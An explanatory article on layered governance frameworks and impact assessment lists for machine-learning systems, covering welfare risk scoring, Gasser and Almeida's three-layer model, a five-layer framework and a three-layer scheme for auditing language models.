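# Layered frameworks and assessment lists for governing the societal effects of machine learning

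## What downstream effects are and how governance frameworks assess them

A downstream societal effect of a machine-learning system is a consequence for people, groups or institutions that appears once the system is in use. Machine learning is the branch of computing in which programs derive their rules from examples. Organisations use these programs to help decide who gets a loan, a hospital bed, a job interview or a welfare payment. The effects reach people who never use the software and may not know it exists.

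Since the late 2010s, governments, companies and researchers have proposed two main ways of dealing with these effects. A layered framework divides governance, auditing or evaluation into levels, each with its own focus and tools. An assessment list is a fixed set of questions that an organisation answers about a system, sometimes to produce a score. Many lists are impact assessments, which are documented procedures for identifying a system's likely effects and deciding what to do about them, usually before the system is used.

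### A model that ranks benefit claims

Suppose a welfare office receives 10,000 claims a month and has the staff to check 500. It buys a model that estimates how likely each claim is to contain a mistake, and caseworkers check the 500 with the highest scores. Payment stops during a check, which takes six weeks.

A model error is a wrong estimate. If 100 of the 500 claims turn out to be in order, the model has raised 100 false alarms. The downstream effects are the consequences of the checks: claimants cannot pay their rent, a landlord runs short of money, and caseworkers stop reading files the model did not flag. Errors and effects only partly overlap. A false alarm that a caseworker dismisses in a minute hurts nobody. Most of the other 400 claimants may only have misread a form, but they also wait six weeks. A more accurate model would not shorten their wait, because the model was right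 about them.

Raji, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Predictions and Interventions*, give this chain of events a notation. The model takes what the office knows about a person, $X$, and returns a risk score, $R$. A threshold turns the score into a label, $\hat{Y}$, here "check" or "do not check". A caseworker then makes a decision, $D$, and the person ends up with an outcome, $Y$. The whole process takes place under a policy change, $Z$, which consists of the office's choice to bring in the model and its rules about how staff should respond to it. On their account, a score can change an outcome only by changing a decision, so a test of accuracy alone leaves out the part of the chain where the effects arise.

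A systemic effect comes from many uses or many deployers together and may be invisible in any single use. If the housing office, the tax office and the neighbouring cities all buy the same model, every copy can flag a person with an irregular income as suspicious, and that person can lose several payments at once while each office sees only one routine check. In *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, argues that European law has a gap here because rules written for discrete, identifiable harms have trouble catching effects that build up from many individually lawful design decisions.

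In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm. Individual harm falls on an identifiable person, collective harm is the sum of such harms across a group, and societal harm damages an interest that everybody shares. In one of Smuha's examples, officials making welfare decisions stop reviewing a system's output properly because they cannot judge it and face a backlog. This weakens public accountability for lawful decisions, which also harms people who will never claim a benefit.

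### What each party can see

The developer is the organisation that builds the model, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it on or for other people, whether it built or bought the system. In the example, the developer is a software firm and the deployer is the welfare office. A regulator supervises both, and the affected person experiences the result.

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied 186 reports that developers released with their models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They conclude that only developers can report with authority on where the data came from, who did the labelling and moderation, what the model cost and what infrastructure it runs on. But developers often know little about the settings in which customers use their models, so the firm in the example knows its false-alarm rate but may never hear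 about the six weeks.

The deployer, by contrast, holds the case files and makes the decisions but can inspect little of a model it has bought. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, argue that each party in a supply chain generally sees and controls only the component it manages. They imagine an employee who tells a company's support chatbot about feeling overwhelmed. One component retrieves recent messages about deadlines, another firm's classifier labels the case a mental-health crisis, a language model writes a response to the crisis, and the employee ends up with a formal report on file. Nobody in the chain intended this outcome, and an auditor who tested the components one at a time could miss it.

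A regulator sees what the law requires other parties to disclose. Where the law does not require disclosure, outsiders start with very little information. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) cites a count of 234 algorithms in Latin America's public sector, with little or no public information on which are in use, who runs them or how well they perform.

If the law relies on individuals to complain, some of a system's effects will go unreported. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Katyal, 2019) describes a discrimination complaint over job advertisements that employers could aim at men only. Finding complainants was hard because, as their lawyer put it, "You don't know, as a Facebook user, what you're not seeing." Smuha adds two more obstacles. People who do notice a harm may find it too small to be worth a lawsuit, and people who benefit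 from a system may consent to it even though some of the harm falls on others.

### Three meanings of "layer" and three kinds of list

Writers on AI governance use "layer" in three senses. It can mean a level of governance instruments, as in Urs Gasser and Virgilio Almeida's 2017 model, which separates law, ethics and technical standards. For the welfare office, these would be the benefits statute, a code of conduct for caseworkers and a required accuracy test.

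Auditors use "layer" to mean an object they examine, such as the model by itself or the finished application that contains it. Neumann and Singh find that most audits of language-model systems examine one or the other, and they are concerned about what happens between the two.

Evaluators can assess a machine learning system in progressively wider contexts. In a welfare system, they can study the ranking model on a test set, then the caseworker who reads the ranking, then the welfare system as a whole. Reuel and colleagues divide evaluation into two levels. Base-level evaluation covers properties that a developer can measure without knowing how the model will be used, such as biased associations in its output. Society-level evaluation covers effects that depend on deployment, such as whether that bias leads to systematic discrimination.

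Layers differ from risk tiers, which sort systems by how dangerous they are so that lawmakers can attach duties to each grade. The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example of tiers. *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2026) lists four in the Act: unacceptable (social scoring), high (safety components of critical infrastructure), limited (chatbots) and low. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) lists only three and stresses that the legislator set the boundaries from above. The difference matters less than it seems, since *Self-Service or Not?* also notes that one system can be both high-risk and limited-risk. The benefit-ranking model would probably count as high-risk, but a layered framework would still give its owners instruments to apply at every level, objects to audit and contexts to evaluate.

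Assessment lists vary by purpose. Some are for reflection, such as the European Union's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, where a team works through the questions and keeps the answers. Others produce a score that determines the system's grade, as Canada's questionnaire for federal agencies does. A third kind is required by statute, such as the fundamental rights impact assessment, whose criteria are legally protected rights like privacy and non-discrimination. These kinds can overlap, since Canada's scored questionnaire is also compulsory under a government directive.

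Most lists are self-assessments, completed by the organisation that builds or uses the system. An audit is a structured check against stated criteria by someone independent of the team responsible. Galdon Clavell and Magaard, who work for an auditing organisation, say that an audit must examine a specific system's training data, behaviour or impacts and end in documented findings. By that standard, they do not count thirteen of their own assessments as audits.

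### Where impact assessment comes from

Governance frameworks took their method of assessing downstream effects from environmental law. The US National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required federal agencies to describe the environmental effects of major actions before taking them, and European law imposes a similar duty for projects likely to have significant effects. The assessor estimates the difference a project would make, for example by comparing how polluted a river is likely to be with the project and without it.

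*Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021) compares impact assessment across several fields. It notes that environmental assessments bring together wildlife biologists, archaeologists, chemists and others, and separate the body that wants to build from the regulator that judges the project. Smuha points out that anyone in the European Union can request environmental information, comment on a plan and go to court if the authority ignores those rights, without first showing that they were personally harmed.

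Privacy law kept the written assessment but dropped much of the process around it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires an assessment when data processing is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights. The organisation must describe the processing, assess whether it is necessary, identify the risks and list measures against them. Katyal reports the standard criticisms that organisations have no duty to publish the assessment and that the process has no built-in outside review or public comment period. American privacy assessments likewise leave each agency to judge its own work. The racial impact statements that some US states have adopted since 2007 are weaker still. They forecast whether a new criminal law will disproportionately affect minorities, and legislators receive them for information only.

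Proposals for assessing algorithms drew on both traditions. In 2018 the research institute AI Now proposed assessments that would open public agencies' systems and vendors to public scrutiny. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2019, would have required many companies to assess their systems but let each company decide whether to publish the results. Metcalf and colleagues warn that an organisation that judges itself can end up deciding what the law requires of it, which reduces the assessment to a formality.

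### How an impact can differ from a harm

Their larger argument is that an "impact" is a construct of the assessment, a measurable stand-in that the parties have agreed to count in place of the harm a person suffers. An environmental assessor, for example, measures pollutants in groundwater rather than the illnesses they cause. In the welfare office, the impact might be the difference in flag rates between two ethnic groups, while the harm is an eviction. The office could equalize the flag rates and still cause as many evictions through its six-week stop.

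Two cases show how harms can go unrecorded. In 2018 Facebook commissioned a human rights assessment of its role in Myanmar, where critics accused the platform of playing a key part in a conflict that drove about 650,000 Rohingya refugees into Bangladesh. The assessors followed the international catalogue of rights and recorded impacts on security, privacy and free expression, but did not mention the refugee crisis. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a tool helps staff decide which reports of child abuse to investigate. It predicted whether the agency would hear about a child again or place the child in foster care. Both outcomes come from records of the agency's own activity, which don't include abuse the agency never learns about.

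Metcalf and colleagues also describe a circular problem they call the assessor's regress. An assessment is adequate if it detects the possible harms, but the only way to learn what those harms are is to carry out an assessment. They see no technical solution, but agreement among experts, affected communities and a body with the authority to demand changes can resolve the problem.

This argument rests on history and examples, and does not show that assessments written with affected people track harm more closely. Such consultation is also slow and costly. The argument still leaves room for the stand-ins, since a regulator cannot act on effects that nobody has made comparable. But the concern has held up. Galdon Clavell and Magaard describe an audit of a Latin American system that scored 3.9 million children for risk, using 280 variables from seven administrative sources. In practice, the model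 detected poverty.

*Taking Algorithms to Courts* (2023), a follow-up by Metcalf, Moss and different co-authors, examines what happens when affected people sue. Courts often fail to recognise algorithmic harms as grounds for a case. The paper argues that a duty to assess could help if it gave the public standing and a document to contest.

### Four tests for a framework

We can compare frameworks as different as a theory of governance and a government questionnaire using four tests: which downstream effects the framework covers, whether assessors agree with each other, whether the result changes a decision, and whether anyone has measured outcomes.

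What an assessment covers depends on choices made early. Watkins, Moss and colleagues observe in *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* that deciding what counts as an impact puts some communities' concerns ahead of others', and that the timing of an assessment changes what it can find. Before launch, assessors have only test results and earlier cases to go on. Reports can also lack detail about the impacts they cover. Reuel and colleagues graded the detail of social-impact reporting from 0 (nothing) to 3 (enough to understand the evaluation). Developers' own reports averaged 0.77, while outside evaluations averaged 2.64. Only about 8% of the developers' reports mentioned data and moderation labour.

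Assessor agreement is how closely different people reach the same result with the same tool. Researchers often report it as kappa, a statistic that is 0 when raters agree no more than chance would produce and 1 when they agree completely. Published figures from neighbouring tasks vary widely:

- Four raters sorted 87 requirements of the AI Act into three classes and reached a kappa of 0.69, as *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) reports.
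- In *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), two assessors graded 30 security controls from 0 to 3. They gave the same grade 60% of the time and came within one grade 96.7% of the time.
- Three experts rated AI responses on mental health for *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026). Only about 27% of the variation in their ratings reflected real differences between the responses.

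Where each grade carries its own legal duties, a gap of one grade changes what the deployer must do. The mental-health result is more troubling because the experts disagreed over what an AI system should do at all, rather than through carelessness, and clearer instructions would not settle that. Even high agreement does not guarantee a sound assessment, since raters with the same training can miss the same problems.

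Whether a result changes a decision depends partly on who receives it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard count three audits in their own record, and two of them, including the one on child welfare, remain unpublished. Audits can also lead to change when the auditors have no formal power. The Gender Shades study showed that commercial face-analysis products performed worst on darker-skinned women. A follow-up a year later, described by Metcalf and colleagues, found significantly less bias in the products the first study had named than in products it had not. The auditors had no authority over any of the companies, but their findings were publicized, unlike those of a confidential self-assessment.

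Measured outcomes are the rarest evidence. For the systems themselves, Raji and colleagues call the evidence of social benefit "slim or inconsistent at best". Some schools that adopted software to predict dropout saw graduation rates rise, while other districts found weak effects or none. The quantity to estimate, for a yes-or-no decision, is the average treatment effect,

$$\text{ATE} = \mathbb{E}[Y(1) - Y(0)],$$

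where $Y(1)$ is a person's outcome if the decision goes one way and $Y(0)$ the outcome if it goes the other. Nobody observes both for the same person, so researchers need some variation to exploit: outcomes before and after the system arrived or, better, a lottery that decides which cases come with a score. They also need data that link scores, decisions and outcomes, and these are often missing. New York City publishes a good deal about how well its pretrial risk tool predicts, but not how release decisions shift with the score.

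The same reasoning applies to a governance framework. For example, a ministry could introduce an assessment list in one welfare office at a time, in random order, and compare how many claimants at each office fall behind on their rent.

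## Gasser and Almeida's three-layer governance model

*A Layered Model for AI Governance* (Gasser and Almeida, 2017) sorts the tools for governing AI into three layers: technical, ethical, and social and legal. At the time, Urs Gasser ran Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. Virgilio Almeida is a Brazilian computer scientist. Their article takes up only five pages in an engineering magazine, but several later authors have tried to extend or correct it.

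### Why they wanted layers

Policy papers of the time tended to present AI as a list of issues. Gasser and Almeida reproduce one such list, covering justice and equality, the use of force, safety and certification, privacy, and the effects of automation on jobs and taxes. They suggest focusing on three problems that make each issue hard to address, rather than on the list itself.

The first problem Gasser and Almeida describe is information asymmetry. Few people understand how AI systems work, so developers know far more than consumers or policymakers do, and governance has to include ways of spreading that knowledge. The second is a lack of agreement about norms. People in different places will weigh AI's benefits and risks differently, so they need somewhere to argue about the trade-offs. The third is a mismatch between the tools of government and the technology. Even a legislature that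 understood AI and knew what its voters wanted would struggle to choose effective rules for something so complex and uncertain. Gasser and Almeida say little more about this mismatch, but *A Practical Multilevel Governance Framework for Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Pöhler, Diepold and Wallach, 2024) describes it more concretely as a "pacing problem", in which regulators work slowly and from a fixed picture of a technology while companies release new applications quickly.

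Because of these problems, Gasser and Almeida argue against command-and-control regulation, in which the state writes detailed rules and punishes violators. They prefer arrangements in which governments share the work with companies and civil society, as in the governance of the internet or nanotechnology. Many such arrangements are modular, and layering is one form of modularity.

The three problems are good reasons to share the work, but weaker reasons to prefer soft rules to hard ones, because an outside ethics committee also knows less than the developer and a voluntary code also needs people to agree on norms. A legal duty to disclose might reduce information asymmetry more than either. The problems also don't show that the shared work divides into layers. Gasser and Almeida base that division on an analogy with computer networks.

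### Layers in computer networks

Gasser and Almeida base their account on Yoo's *Protocol Layering and Internet Policy* (2013), which explains modularity as a way to manage complex systems. A designer groups tasks that depend heavily on one another into a module and draws the boundaries where dependence is low. In a system of twelve parts, 66 pairs of parts could affect each other. If the designer can sort the parts into a stack of three modules with four parts each, only 18 pairs within modules and two boundaries between them remain to check.

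Modules connect through an interface, an agreed format for what they pass to each other, and the rest of each module stays hidden from the others. A computer can use any printer with a USB port because it only has to send data in the right format. The printer manufacturer can switch from inkjet to laser without telling computer makers.

In a layered system, each module uses the one below, serves the one above, and interacts with no others. The standard example is the Open System Interconnection (OSI) model of the late 1970s, which divides a computer network into seven layers. Yoo compares the principle to office mail. An employee puts a memo in an internal envelope, the mail room puts that envelope, unopened, into a postal one, and the post office puts the postal envelope into a shipping container. Everyone reads only the outside of what they receive, so the post office could change its containers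 without the employee noticing.

Gasser and Almeida also draw on a looser precedent, Clark's (2010) *Characterizing Cyberspace*, which describes cyberspace as four layers: people, information, the logical layer of software services and protocols, and the physical machines and cables. Clark admits that dependence between these layers is "much less precise" than in a technical stack, where the lower layers work without regard to the upper ones. In cyberspace, people both use information and create it. Clark is more interested in who holds power in such a system. One way to find out is to follow a common action, such as opening a web page, and note who could block or change it at each step. Gasser and Almeida adopt Clark's idea of layers but not this method.

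### What goes into each layer

The three layers sit between society and AI applications. The technical layer, at the bottom, consists of algorithms and data. Its instruments are principles for accountable algorithms and rules for collecting and managing data without discriminating by race, sex, disability and similar traits. Developers do most of this work.

The ethical layer contains principles that apply to every kind of AI system. Gasser and Almeida would draw these from human rights and from professional bodies such as the IEEE, but they do not say who should apply them to a particular product.

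The top layer, the social and legal one, covers creating institutions and assigning their responsibilities. As an example, Gasser and Almeida cite legal scholar Matthew Scherer's proposal for a public body that could define AI, certify systems, and exempt some research settings from strict liability (liability without proof of fault). They also imagine a global committee of governments, companies and others that would curate shared principles. New rules would start from existing law and what the two lower layers had produced.

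The layers can develop at different times. In the near term, people would work on standards and principles for algorithms. In the medium and long term, states would legislate for mature applications, and society might need some of the layers only if the risks proved "substantial and concrete". This order helps with the pacing problem, because a committee can revise a principle faster than a parliament can amend a statute, but compliance is voluntary until states legislate. In United Nations University's *We Keep Debating AI Law and AI Governance Separately* (2026), Tshilidzi Marwala complains that ethical frameworks often list principles without saying who is accountable for harm. Marwala also uses three layers (law, governance, and the balancing of trade-offs) and insists that none can replace another.

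Gasser and Almeida give one example of a harm, in which an application analyses an insurance company's data and charges a group of people higher premiums because of their gender or age. They say this violates the principle of equal or fair treatment. They use the example only for the ethical layer, but applying it to all three layers is more revealing.

In the technical layer, the developer would record which variables the insurer's model uses and test whether it predicts claims equally well for each group. If it does, and older drivers in this company's data do cost more, the insurer's model passes. In the ethical layer, Gasser and Almeida would fail it. The insurer could reply that charging everyone according to expected cost is equal treatment, and that a flat premium makes low-cost customers pay for high-cost ones. In the social and legal layer, a legislature might ban pricing by gender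 and allow it by age. The same premium would then be accurate, legal and arguably unfair, and the three-layer model has no rule for which verdict should prevail.

### A checklist inside the technical layer

Layered frameworks can include assessment lists, as this technical layer does. Gasser and Almeida fill much of it with five principles (responsibility, explainability, accuracy, auditability and fairness) and a questionnaire called a social impact statement. Both came out of a July 2016 meeting at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. Abiteboul, Miklau and colleagues (2016) report in *Data, Responsibly (Dagstuhl Seminar 16291)* that the meeting brought computer scientists, many of them specialists in data management, together with social scientists and data journalists.

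The seminar's list, in the report by Abiteboul and colleagues, has seven principles. The published version, *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* by Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, has five. It leaves out privacy and the impact of human experimentation on the grounds that other documents cover them well.

Developers answer the questions at the design stage, then return to them before and after launch. They have to say who is responsible if the product harms users, what the realistic worst cases are if it makes errors, and which groups it may put at an advantage or disadvantage. The statement also suggests steps to take:

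- check a random sample of the data by hand and publish the error rate;
- compare false positives and false negatives across groups;
- let outsiders query the system and test its responses;
- plan how to retire the system once active development ends.

The developer publishes the statement at launch, which is more than European data protection law requires of privacy assessments. But nobody outside the company reviews the answers, and a poor answer has no consequence. Diakopoulos and colleagues left some terms "purposefully under-specified" to make the principles widely applicable, so two teams could reasonably describe the same system differently. Most of the questions about harm concern errors, so the developer of the benefit-ranking model could answer them thoroughly without mentioning the six-week wait of claimants whom the model flagged correctly. The OECD lists the statement in its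 *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*.

### Whether law, ethics and code have interfaces

Developers who followed Gasser and Almeida would adopt the principles, publish the impact statement and keep discrimination out of their data. Regulators would build institutions and later write rules. Deployers hardly appear, although the welfare office, rather than its software supplier, stops payments during a check. The paper mostly describes what people "can" or "could" do. It assigns no duties and sets no threshold at which a risk becomes substantial enough to legislate. It also does not explain how a failure in one layer would reach another. If the insurer's developer found that the model overcharged older drivers, the framework would not oblige the company to tell a regulator.

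In a computer network, each layer passes data to the next in a specified format. It is hard to find an equivalent between law, ethics and code, which depend on each other most where a designer would want to separate them. Fairness, for example, is a comparison of error rates in the technical layer, a principle of equal treatment in the ethical layer and a ban on discrimination in the legal layer. If a court reads the ban differently, the developer has to run a different comparison. The technical layer alone cannot settle which comparison to use because, as Friedler and two co-authors told the Dagstuhl seminar, the definitions of fairness in different papers seem mutually incompatible.

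The layers could also be ordered differently. The Michael Dukakis Institute's *AIWS 7 Layer Model to Build Next Generation Democracy* has many of the same elements but puts ethics below technology, whereas Gasser and Almeida put it above. An engineer who swapped two layers of a computer network, by contrast, would have to rebuild the interfaces around them.

Information hiding makes the analogy even harder to defend. Network layers work well because each can ignore the inner workings of the others, but Gasser and Almeida complain that policymakers cannot see inside AI systems. A regulator who ignored the inner workings of the technical layer would preserve the information asymmetry that Gasser and Almeida want to reduce.

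Lawyers have disagreed about how much layers should shape policy even for the internet. In *The Layers Principle*, Lawrence Solum and Minn Chung argue that a regulator should target the layer where it wants an effect, or a nearby one, because rules that cross layers cover too much or too little. That advice is hard to follow for AI. In *Understanding Global AI Governance Through a Three-Layer Framework*, Sabbah and Uziel (2026) divide AI into infrastructure, a logical layer of models and software, and a social layer of applications and their users. They observe that a rule about fair outcomes, which belongs to the social layer, may require developers to change training data in the logical layer. They call their framework descriptive and concede that data and AI agents cut across its layers.

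Gasser and Almeida could make a similar reply, since they offer their model as a "helpful heuristic" for seeing how principles, policies, norms and laws can work together. This answers much of the criticism, because a ministry could use the model without an interface to notice that it has been relying on an ethics code where it needs a statute. But such a heuristic cannot settle the insurance case either. Yoo's warning about the internet, that engineering concepts can give "a veneer of technological legitimacy" to a normative claim, also applies here. Letting companies work on principles first and legislating later is a political choice, and a diagram with law as the top layer can make it look like a fact about design.

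### Attempts to connect the layers

Later authors have mostly tried to add what the model leaves out. *Putting AI Ethics into Practice* (2022) adds the organisation that deploys the AI system. It treats Gasser and Almeida's layers as requirements "with different logics" and proposes three others: the environment, the organisation and the AI system itself.

Pöhler and colleagues concentrate on the links between six levels of governance: international bodies, nations, industries, organisations, teams and individuals. Higher levels can enforce rules on lower ones, and lower levels can participate in making the rules above them. For example, a company can impose a code of conduct on its project teams, and a developer can help write a national standard. Links can also skip levels. The framework shows who could influence whom, but someone still has to decide what information passes through each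 link and what happens when that information is bad.

Basir (2025), in *The Social Responsibility Stack*, comes closest to a real interface by turning a value into a number. The example is fairness in a system that decides which hospital patients need urgent care. The first of Basir's six layers breaks fairness down into parts, such as equal access and similar error rates, and sets a limit for each:

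$$\left| \text{FNR}_{g_i} - \text{FNR}_{g_j} \right| \le \epsilon$$

Here $\text{FNR}_{g}$ is the false-negative rate for group $g$, the share of urgent patients in that group whom the system misses, and $\epsilon$ is the largest gap allowed between any two groups. Designers build the limit into the model, and auditors monitor the gap once the system is in use. A gap larger than $\epsilon$ triggers a review or a return to an earlier version, and a governance body makes the final decision.

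An auditor can check this limit without understanding the model, as an interface should allow. The ethical argument is now about which measure to use and how large $\epsilon$ should be. For the insurer, a limit on differences in prediction error would not affect pricing by age, while a limit on differences in premiums would largely end it. Basir wants participatory or institutional processes to choose the values, so the disagreement about norms returns at the first layer.

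Another option is to govern without layers. In *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), a technologist, a lawyer and an economist each examine the same problem, and ethics is used where their answers don't settle it. The economist asks who bears the cost of a harm and who has an incentive to prevent it. Gasser and Almeida's layers have no obvious place for these questions, though they are directly relevant to whether an insurer would follow a voluntary code.

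### The five-layer framework of 2025

Agarwal and Nene (2025) make the most developed attempt to connect law to practice in *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance*. They object that earlier layered models, including Gasser and Almeida's and a three-layer scheme for auditing language models, leave it unclear how the layers interact and how to assess compliance across them. Their framework starts with law, which Gasser and Almeida expected to come later, and each layer narrows the one before. A law might require AI systems to be fair, a standard would define what fairness requires, a procedure would set out how to test for it, software would run the test, and a certifier would confirm the result.

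Agarwal and Nene apply the framework to AI fairness, which regulators and researchers have studied heavily, and to AI incident reporting, which had received much less attention.

| Layer | Main owners | Fairness | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laws and policies | Governments, multilateral bodies | EU AI Act and OECD principles; a national strategy in India | Some EU duties for high-risk systems, no universal structure |
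| Standards | Standards organisations | An international report on bias; an Indian fairness standard | No accepted definition of an incident |
| Assessment procedures | Standards organisations | International drafts; the Indian standard | Each database has its own methods |
| Tools and metrics | Academia, researchers, industry | Several open-source toolkits; an Indian tool in development | Manual data entry |
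| Certification | Developers, auditors | Few schemes; early discussions in India | None |

On fairness, they find plenty of software for measuring bias but very few bodies that certify the results. They also find a gap near the top of the chain, because the AI Act requires providers to check high-risk systems for bias without giving detailed procedures or benchmarks. India has no AI-specific law, but its Telecommunication Engineering Centre has a fairness standard that includes a bias-risk questionnaire, thresholds for unfair bias, and tests. The standard covers only tabular data and models that learn from labelled examples, so it would suit an insurer's pricing model better than a chatbot.

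Incident reporting had gaps in every layer. Two voluntary databases collect cases, but they define incidents differently, so their records are hard to compare. Computer security specialists, by contrast, share a catalogue of vulnerabilities.

Agarwal and Nene say that the case studies validate the framework. The studies do show that it can organise a scattered field and identify missing pieces, which is useful to a standards body deciding what to work on next. But what counts as missing depends on the framework. Any field without a certification scheme has a gap in the fifth layer, whether or not certification would help anyone, so it is hard to see what result could have counted against the framework. Agarwal and Nene also chose both fields and did the mapping themselves, and they do not report whether other people would find the same gaps. The metrics in the fairness study include a score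 that Agarwal helped to design.

Neither case study follows a system into use. Agarwal and Nene compare documents, tools and institutions, but do not measure whether a fairness certificate changes a company's decisions or benefits its customers. An insurer could pass every test of its model's error rates and still price older drivers out of cover. Agarwal and Nene acknowledge part of this problem when they ask for future standards to assess broader societal impacts as well as technical fairness. They also warn that small companies may lack the money and expertise for detailed assessments, so even a complete set of layers could apply mainly to firms that can afford it.

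## Auditing language models in three layers

Agarwal and Nene criticized, among other things, a three-layer scheme for auditing language models that Jakob Mökander, Jonas Schuett, Hannah Rose Kirk and Luciano Floridi published in 2023. A language model, such as the one ChatGPT runs on, is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict how a passage continues. Mökander and colleagues want independent auditors to examine the company that develops the model, the model itself, and the products that other companies build on it.

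### A model with no single purpose

Most earlier AI audits dealt with systems that performed one task, such as screening job applicants or classifying medical images. Auditors could base their criteria on that task. For a program that looks for tumours in X-rays, for example, they could count the tumours it missed.

One company trains a general language model for no single use, and many others adapt it to write code, translate leaflets or summarise patients' notes. An auditor who examines only the model cannot tell whether it will discriminate unlawfully, because that depends on which decisions people use it for and on the law where they live.

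Auditing only the products doesn't work either. If the model has learned to associate nursing with women, each product's auditor has to discover this separately, usually without seeing the training data. The firm that built the product can only work around the problem. When a product harms someone, that firm can blame the model, and the model's developer can blame how the firm used it.

Mökander and colleagues therefore combine the two audits with a third, of the developer's organisation. They want outsiders to do all three, because managers can ignore in-house auditors whose advice threatens the business. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Boeing's 737 MAX, two of which crashed, killing 346 people. Boeing certified 96% of the plane's parts itself, and 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported "undue pressure"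 from management.

The developer still has to cooperate, since nobody else knows the model as well. Mökander and colleagues accept that this raises doubts about how independent the auditor can remain.

### What the auditors examine

| | Governance audit | Model audit | Application audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | The model developer's organisation | The general model and its training data | A product built on the model |
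| Timing | Before companies adapt the model | After pre-training, before release | Before launch and during use |
| Criteria | Sound risk management, complete records, clear responsibilities | Performance, robustness, information security, truthfulness | Law, ethics codes, the model's permitted uses, effects on people and the environment |
| Evidence | Staff, facilities, internal documents, training data and methods | The model's parameters, training data and objectives | The product's inputs and outputs, public documentation |
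| Output | Full report to management, with extracts for regulators and product firms | Report on the model's abilities and limits | Public report or summary, and logs of effects |

Governance auditors review how the developer manages risk, compile a chronological record of how it designed, trained and tested the model, and map who is responsible for what. They need more access than the other two audits require, under confidentiality agreements, because they should also look at risky projects that the developer would rather not discuss in public. They can recommend changes, but the developer decides whether to make them.

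Model auditors assess a model after pre-training, the long first stage in which it learns from general text. Since they can't test every possible use, Mökander and colleagues tell them to choose traits that are relevant to social risks, carry over into products and can be measured. The four traits in the table are examples. Robustness is how well the model copes with unusual prompts, and information security is how hard it is for an attacker to extract personal details from the training data. For truthfulness, the auditor could use a test that gives a percentage score on 817 questions in 38 subject areas, though a high score would not show that the model is reliable in a specialised field.

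Application audits have two parts. In a functionality audit, the auditor checks that the product's purpose is lawful and fits the uses the model's developer allows. In an impact audit, the auditor sets the purpose aside and studies how the product's outputs affect different groups. This involves trials in a controlled setting and plausible scenarios before launch, and continuous monitoring afterward. If the effects are unacceptable, the firm has to redesign or withdraw the product.

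Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for everyone who develops and distributes language models, but would use application audits more selectively. This is a strange priority for anyone interested in downstream effects, because the compulsory audits would miss much of the discrimination these models cause. They say that discrimination depends on context and that auditors can assess it best in the finished product.

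### Three audits of one recruitment assistant

Suppose a software firm builds a recruitment assistant on a large developer's general model. Employers upload CVs, and the assistant summarises each one and proposes a shortlist. The audits could then run as follows:

1. The governance auditor visits the model's developer. Its usage policy lets customers summarise CVs but forbids them to reject applicants automatically. Its records show that non-native speakers of English wrote little of the training text. Nobody at the company handles reports of harm from customers, so the auditor recommends appointing someone.
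2. The model auditor reads those records and tests how the model summarises text by non-native speakers. It leaves out a relevant fact in 9% of these summaries, against 4% for native speakers. The auditor lists this among the model's limits.
3. Before the assistant goes on sale, the application auditor compares it with the usage policy and the list of limits. A recruiter must approve every shortlist, as the policy requires. To test the known weakness, the auditor submits each sample CV twice, once in native and once in non-native phrasing. The firm changes its instructions to the model until both versions rank about equally.
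4. After launch, the auditor monitors the results. In six months, employers shortlist 360 of 3,000 applicants with local degrees (12%) and 70 of 1,000 with foreign degrees (7%). The logs show that the assistant often describes foreign degrees vaguely.
5. The firm sends these logs to the model's developer, who can retrain the model or add foreign degrees to its list of limits. A year later, the governance auditor checks whether the person appointed after the first audit received the logs and acted on them.

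The gap in the fourth step may reflect unfair treatment by the assistant, or the two groups may simply differ in experience. Monitoring revealed this possible unfairness, which the test before launch had missed because it varied only the phrasing.

Agarwal and Nene's complaint that the scheme leaves the links between layers unclear is therefore only partly right. Mökander and colleagues say which document goes to whom, but not how detailed the list of limits must be, how large a gap should trigger action, or what happens if the developer ignores the logs. A common record might help with the first of these problems. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes working software that puts events from training, deployment and monitoring into one log that shows any tampering. It doesn't test whether companies behave differently when such a log exists, leaving that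 to later field experiments.

This procedure largely leaves out the employer. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for companies that build on these models, but thought there were too many such companies for the audits to be practical. An application auditor might notice that recruiters approve every shortlist within seconds, but no one is responsible for examining how the employer trains or supervises them.

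The procedure also offers little to a rejected applicant. In *LAAF*, a review of 122 studies of accountability for language models, Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) object that the three-layer scheme covers only auditing, not accountability as a whole. They organise the field into four layers, including one for human oversight and one for governance and redress. They also object that the scheme does not refer to the laws now in force. This second objection is a little harsh, since the scheme was published in 2023, when the EU's AI Act was still a proposal.

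### Disputes over measurement, auditors and money

Mökander and colleagues raise several problems with their own scheme, including construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. Philosophers still disagree about what truth is, so a truthfulness score may look more exact than the idea behind it. Mökander and colleagues reply that courts settle questions of truth every day without waiting for philosophers to agree, and that auditors can likewise use workable measures and improve them.

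This works better for truthfulness than for fairness, because definitions of fairness conflict and Mökander and colleagues call the choice between them political. An auditor who gives the recruitment assistant a fairness score has already chosen one of those definitions on the applicants' behalf.

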